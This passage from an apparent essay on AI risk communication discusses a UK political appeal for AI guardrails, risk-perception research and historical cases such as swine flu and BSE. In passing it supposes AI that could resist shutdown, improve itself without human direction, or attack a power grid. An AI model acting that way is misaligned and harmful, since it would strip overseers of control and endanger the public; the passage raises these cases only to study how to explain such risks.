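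Burnham based the appeal on expert warnings, not on polls. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before, warning that no known method can ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. Burnham was especially worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. As science secretary, Michelle Donelan had likewise cited "countless experts" who warned of humans losing control, in a speech at Guildhall.

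Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. This is a claim about legitimacy, and it needs different support from the claim about danger. The institute's letter is evidence that developers may be unable to control their systems. An election gives Burnham authority to act in Britain, but other countries would have to accept the compact themselves. None of the guardrails is a pause, but the first would have much the same effect if it barred companies from releasing a model until they had shown that people can reliably stop it.

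### Telling people about a danger they cannot control

Officials and researchers must also decide how to talk about AI risk with people who are already worried. The American communication consultant Peter Sandman defines risk as hazard plus outrage. Hazard is the technical danger, and outrage is what makes people upset about it, such as having no choice, being treated unfairly or having to depend on someone they distrust. These terms roughly divide up what the psychometric researchers found, but they also suggest different ways to communicate. If the hazard is large and people are calm, as with smoking in the 1950s, officials should try to alarm them. If the hazard is small and people are outraged, more statistics will not help much, and the organisation responsible should admit its mistakes and give people some control.

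This advice is hard to apply to AI because experts disagree about the size of the hazard. A company that assumes the hazard is small may treat every critic as someone to calm down. Outrage can also be justified when the hazard is small, for example when an employer secretly uses AI to rate its workers.

#### Finding out what people already believe

Researchers can study how people think a danger works instead of asking how upset they are. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). Researchers first diagram what experts know about the causes of a harm and the ways to prevent it. Then they hold open-ended interviews in which people explain the danger in their own words, and use a larger survey to find out how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message that corrects the most important errors and gaps,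 and test it before releasing it.

Their work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, shows why this helps. Radon decays within days, and better ventilation can usually solve the problem, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, so they saw little point in testing for it. A leaflet of cancer statistics would not have corrected that belief.

An AI version could start from Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control. Most Americans surveyed by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues thought AI with feelings would be more dangerous than AI without them. If interviews showed that people also think AI without feelings is harmless, a useful message would explain how it could still resist shutdown.

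Fischhoff also recommends drawing a hazard as a chain of events, with a possible remedy at each link. For a car crash, the links include the need to travel, the choice to drive, the loss of control and the injury. Public transport, road barriers and seat belts each break the chain in a different place. For an AI agent that attacks a power grid, developers could train it differently, the grid's operator could deny it access, and engineers could keep a manual backup. The diagram shows people that a danger can have several remedies, even if none works perfectly.

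#### Warnings that include something to do

In 1965, the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets urging them to get a tetanus shot. Some students also received a campus map and help in planning when to go. About 28 percent of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of those who received only a warning. A more frightening leaflet changed students' attitudes but did not clearly increase vaccinations.

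*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, frightening messages influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. Messages without this information still had some effect, so the common belief that they backfire is too strong.

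Most of these studies concerned things people can do for themselves, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Individuals cannot protect themselves from a misaligned AI system in this way. A warning about AI would have to recommend collective action, such as asking a member of parliament to support independent safety tests, and explain how those tests could reduce the danger. Researchers have yet to test whether this would make people more willing to act or less likely to feel helpless.

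### Exaggeration and false reassurance

A warning can do harm if it makes a possible disaster sound certain. In 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Officials had good reason to prepare, but they showed more confidence in their plan than the evidence justified. Someone who announces that AI will kill everyone by 2030 similarly risks losing the public's trust. If that prediction fails, people may ignore the next warning even if it is better founded. A researcher who put the chance at 10 percent would not have been proved wrong, but many people will remember only the frightening part of the estimate.

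Reassurance can fail more dangerously, because people who believe it may take no precautions. In the early 1990s, British ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat despite an outbreak of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. The official inquiry found that the government had believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The public felt betrayed when the danger turned out to be real.

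Burnham's fourth guardrail could create the same temptation. A government can raise public confidence in AI by making the systems safer or by playing down what might go wrong. Until researchers can show that safety techniques work on more capable systems, an honest official would have to say that nobody can yet guarantee control, explain what the government is doing about it, and let independent experts publish their findings, even alarming ones.
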